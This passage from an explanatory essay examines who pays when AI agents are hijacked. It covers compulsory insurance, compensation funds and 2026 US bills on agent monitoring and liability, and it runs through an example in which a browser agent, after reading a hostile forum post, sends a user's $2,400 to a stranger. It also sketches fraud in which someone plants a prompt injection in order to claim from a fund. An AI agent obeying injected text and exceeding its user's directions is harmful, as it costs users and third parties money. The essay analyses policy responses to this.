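*The Agent Economy* (2026) discusses making liability insurance compulsory for every agent. The insurer would pay the victim first and then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Mara would get her $2,400 without working out whether to blame the vendor or the forum, and an insurer could hire experts that she can't afford. The EU's new payment rules will work similarly when a bank refunds a customer and then claims from a platform.

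The same proposal would start with sponsor liability, which makes an agent's creator or operator pay, and move gradually towards insurance and cryptocurrency deposits. The stated drawback of sponsor liability is that sponsors would control their agents tightly to limit what they might owe. But tighter control over payments would have saved Mara money.

In the worked example, insurance without precautions would cost $2 for each hostile post an agent reads, before the insurer's expenses. With marking, it would cost $0.80, plus $0.50 for the marking. But a flat premium or levy would charge careful and careless vendors the same, so it would pay victims without encouraging prevention. Premiums would have to depend on each agent's risk, which public benchmarks such as Gray Swan's could help insurers estimate.

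Insurers are far from ready to cover AI risks. Douglas cites a report that more than 90% of their exposure is in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Hijackings could also produce many claims at once, because a single post can reach thousands of agents. Ball would reserve collective insurance for catastrophes and model it on the nuclear industry's federally supported scheme.

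A compensation fund paid for by vendors and platforms could cover people whom ordinary insurance doesn't, including third parties like Mara's sister. It would also attract fraud, because someone could plant a prompt injection, let their own agent send money to a friend and then claim the loss from the fund.

### The 2026 bills

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9, 2026. According to Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the bill would direct NIST to write standards for finding AI agents on an organisation's network, verifying who built them, revoking their access and monitoring them in real time, including detecting prompt injection. Axios reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would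 require tamper-proof logs and be voluntary for most organisations. The bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

The bill addresses agents inside organisations' networks, not a browser agent on Mara's laptop, and its sponsors don't describe any new right to compensation. It could still affect lawsuits, because a court could compare a deployer's precautions with the NIST standards when deciding whether the deployer was careless. This would make Khanna's duty considerably less vague.

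Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closer to Mara's situation. Warner introduced it on July 21 as S. 5051, and it is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It would give people the right to use agents on large platforms, but the agents' providers would have to register with the FTC. Under the June draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026), providers could initially register by vouching for themselves. The FTC or an independent certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate them. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent complied with its duties.

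The draft requires agents to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, follow the user's directions and keep records that the user can see. Sending $2,400 to a stranger went against Mara's directions. Neither terms of service nor user consent could waive these duties, so a vendor couldn't rely on a general warning. A payment Mara had knowingly approved would be different, because it would follow her directions.

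Even so, she probably wouldn't get her money back under the bill. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine finds that it has no rule for dividing losses from unauthorised acts, including those caused by prompt injection, among users, sellers, platforms and providers. The draft leaves enforcement to the FTC and covers only platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, which probably excludes her forum. The firm also notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser, as hers does. A working group would propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and mistakes involving agents, but the bill's description of that task mentions only harm to businesses and the government.

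葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that a bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would amend the CFAA to make developers liable for hacking by their agents if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agents could hack. The bill could cover a vendor whose hijacked agent broke into a stranger's computer. It fits Mara's case poorly because her agent used accounts it was already allowed to open. Her sister might get more help from Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which Wu reports would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

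None of these measures is close to becoming law. Axios reported in September that AI bills had made little progress in this Congress, and any bill still pending in January will lapse.
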